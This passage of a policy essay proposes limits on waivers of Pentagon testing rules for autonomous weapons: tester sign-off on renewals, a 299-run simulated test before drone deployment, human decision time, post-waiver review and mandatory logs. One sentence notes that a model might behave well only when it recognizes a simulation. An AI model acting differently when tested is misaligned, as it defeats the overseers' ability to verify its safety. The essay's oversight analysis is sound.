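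An expiry date alone is a weak limit on a waiver of AI rules. President Bush's surveillance program had to be renewed roughly every 45 days, and it repeatedly was. The renewals mattered in 2004 because another official was supposed to certify the program and refused. Each renewal of an AI waiver should therefore require a written opinion from the Pentagon's chief tester, and the secretary of defense should have to send any objection from the tester to Congress. This would not stop a determined secretary, but it would make a bad renewal harder to hide.

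Requiring a more senior official to sign adds less than it seems to. The directive already requires the deputy secretary's signature, and the president himself signed in the surveillance case. Senior approval discourages trivial requests and gives Congress a specific official to question. But during an attack, the most senior officials have the least time to read test results, so they may approve whatever the commander asks for.

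A short minimum test, agreed in advance, would give officials better evidence. The chief tester could prepare 299 simulated engagements for the drones and add the jamming and target types of the current crisis. If the drones failed none, the result would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. At 25 runs an hour, a test started at hour 6 would finish at hour 18, before the drones deploy. An official would then know that 200 attacks might still include about two wrong ones on average, and could weigh that risk against the missiles falling on the base.

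Such a test would miss a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a simulation, and the simulated jamming might differ from real jamming. The test could also become an excuse for skipping the full series, so it should support a waiver of at most 14 days, while the longer tests continue. If even 12 hours is too long to wait, the deputy secretary could still deploy the drones and run the test at the same time, but would have to recall them if the model failed and they could be reached.

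Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single shot. It proposes a law that gives a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defense. A fixed minimum is easy to build into software and audit. But the Patriot crew had about a minute and still shot down the Tornado, so five seconds would do more to stop an accidental launch than to correct a mistaken belief about the target.

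Review after the event is the easiest remedy to reconcile with a commander's freedom to act, because it delays nothing, but it can come very late. Five inspectors general published an unclassified account of the surveillance program in July 2009, almost eight years after it began. A useful rule would require someone outside the program to review each waiver within 60 days of its end. It would also forbid waiving the requirement to keep logs, because without them the reviewer would have to rely on the memories of the people under review.

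Congress could put these terms into law by codifying the directive with a limited waiver. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that such a detailed statute could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to correct rules that proved too rigid. An expiry date is reasonable for technical standards that may soon be out of date. It is riskier for the waiver limits, which would lapse when they were most needed if Congress deadlocked during a war. Those limits should stay in force until Congress repeals them.
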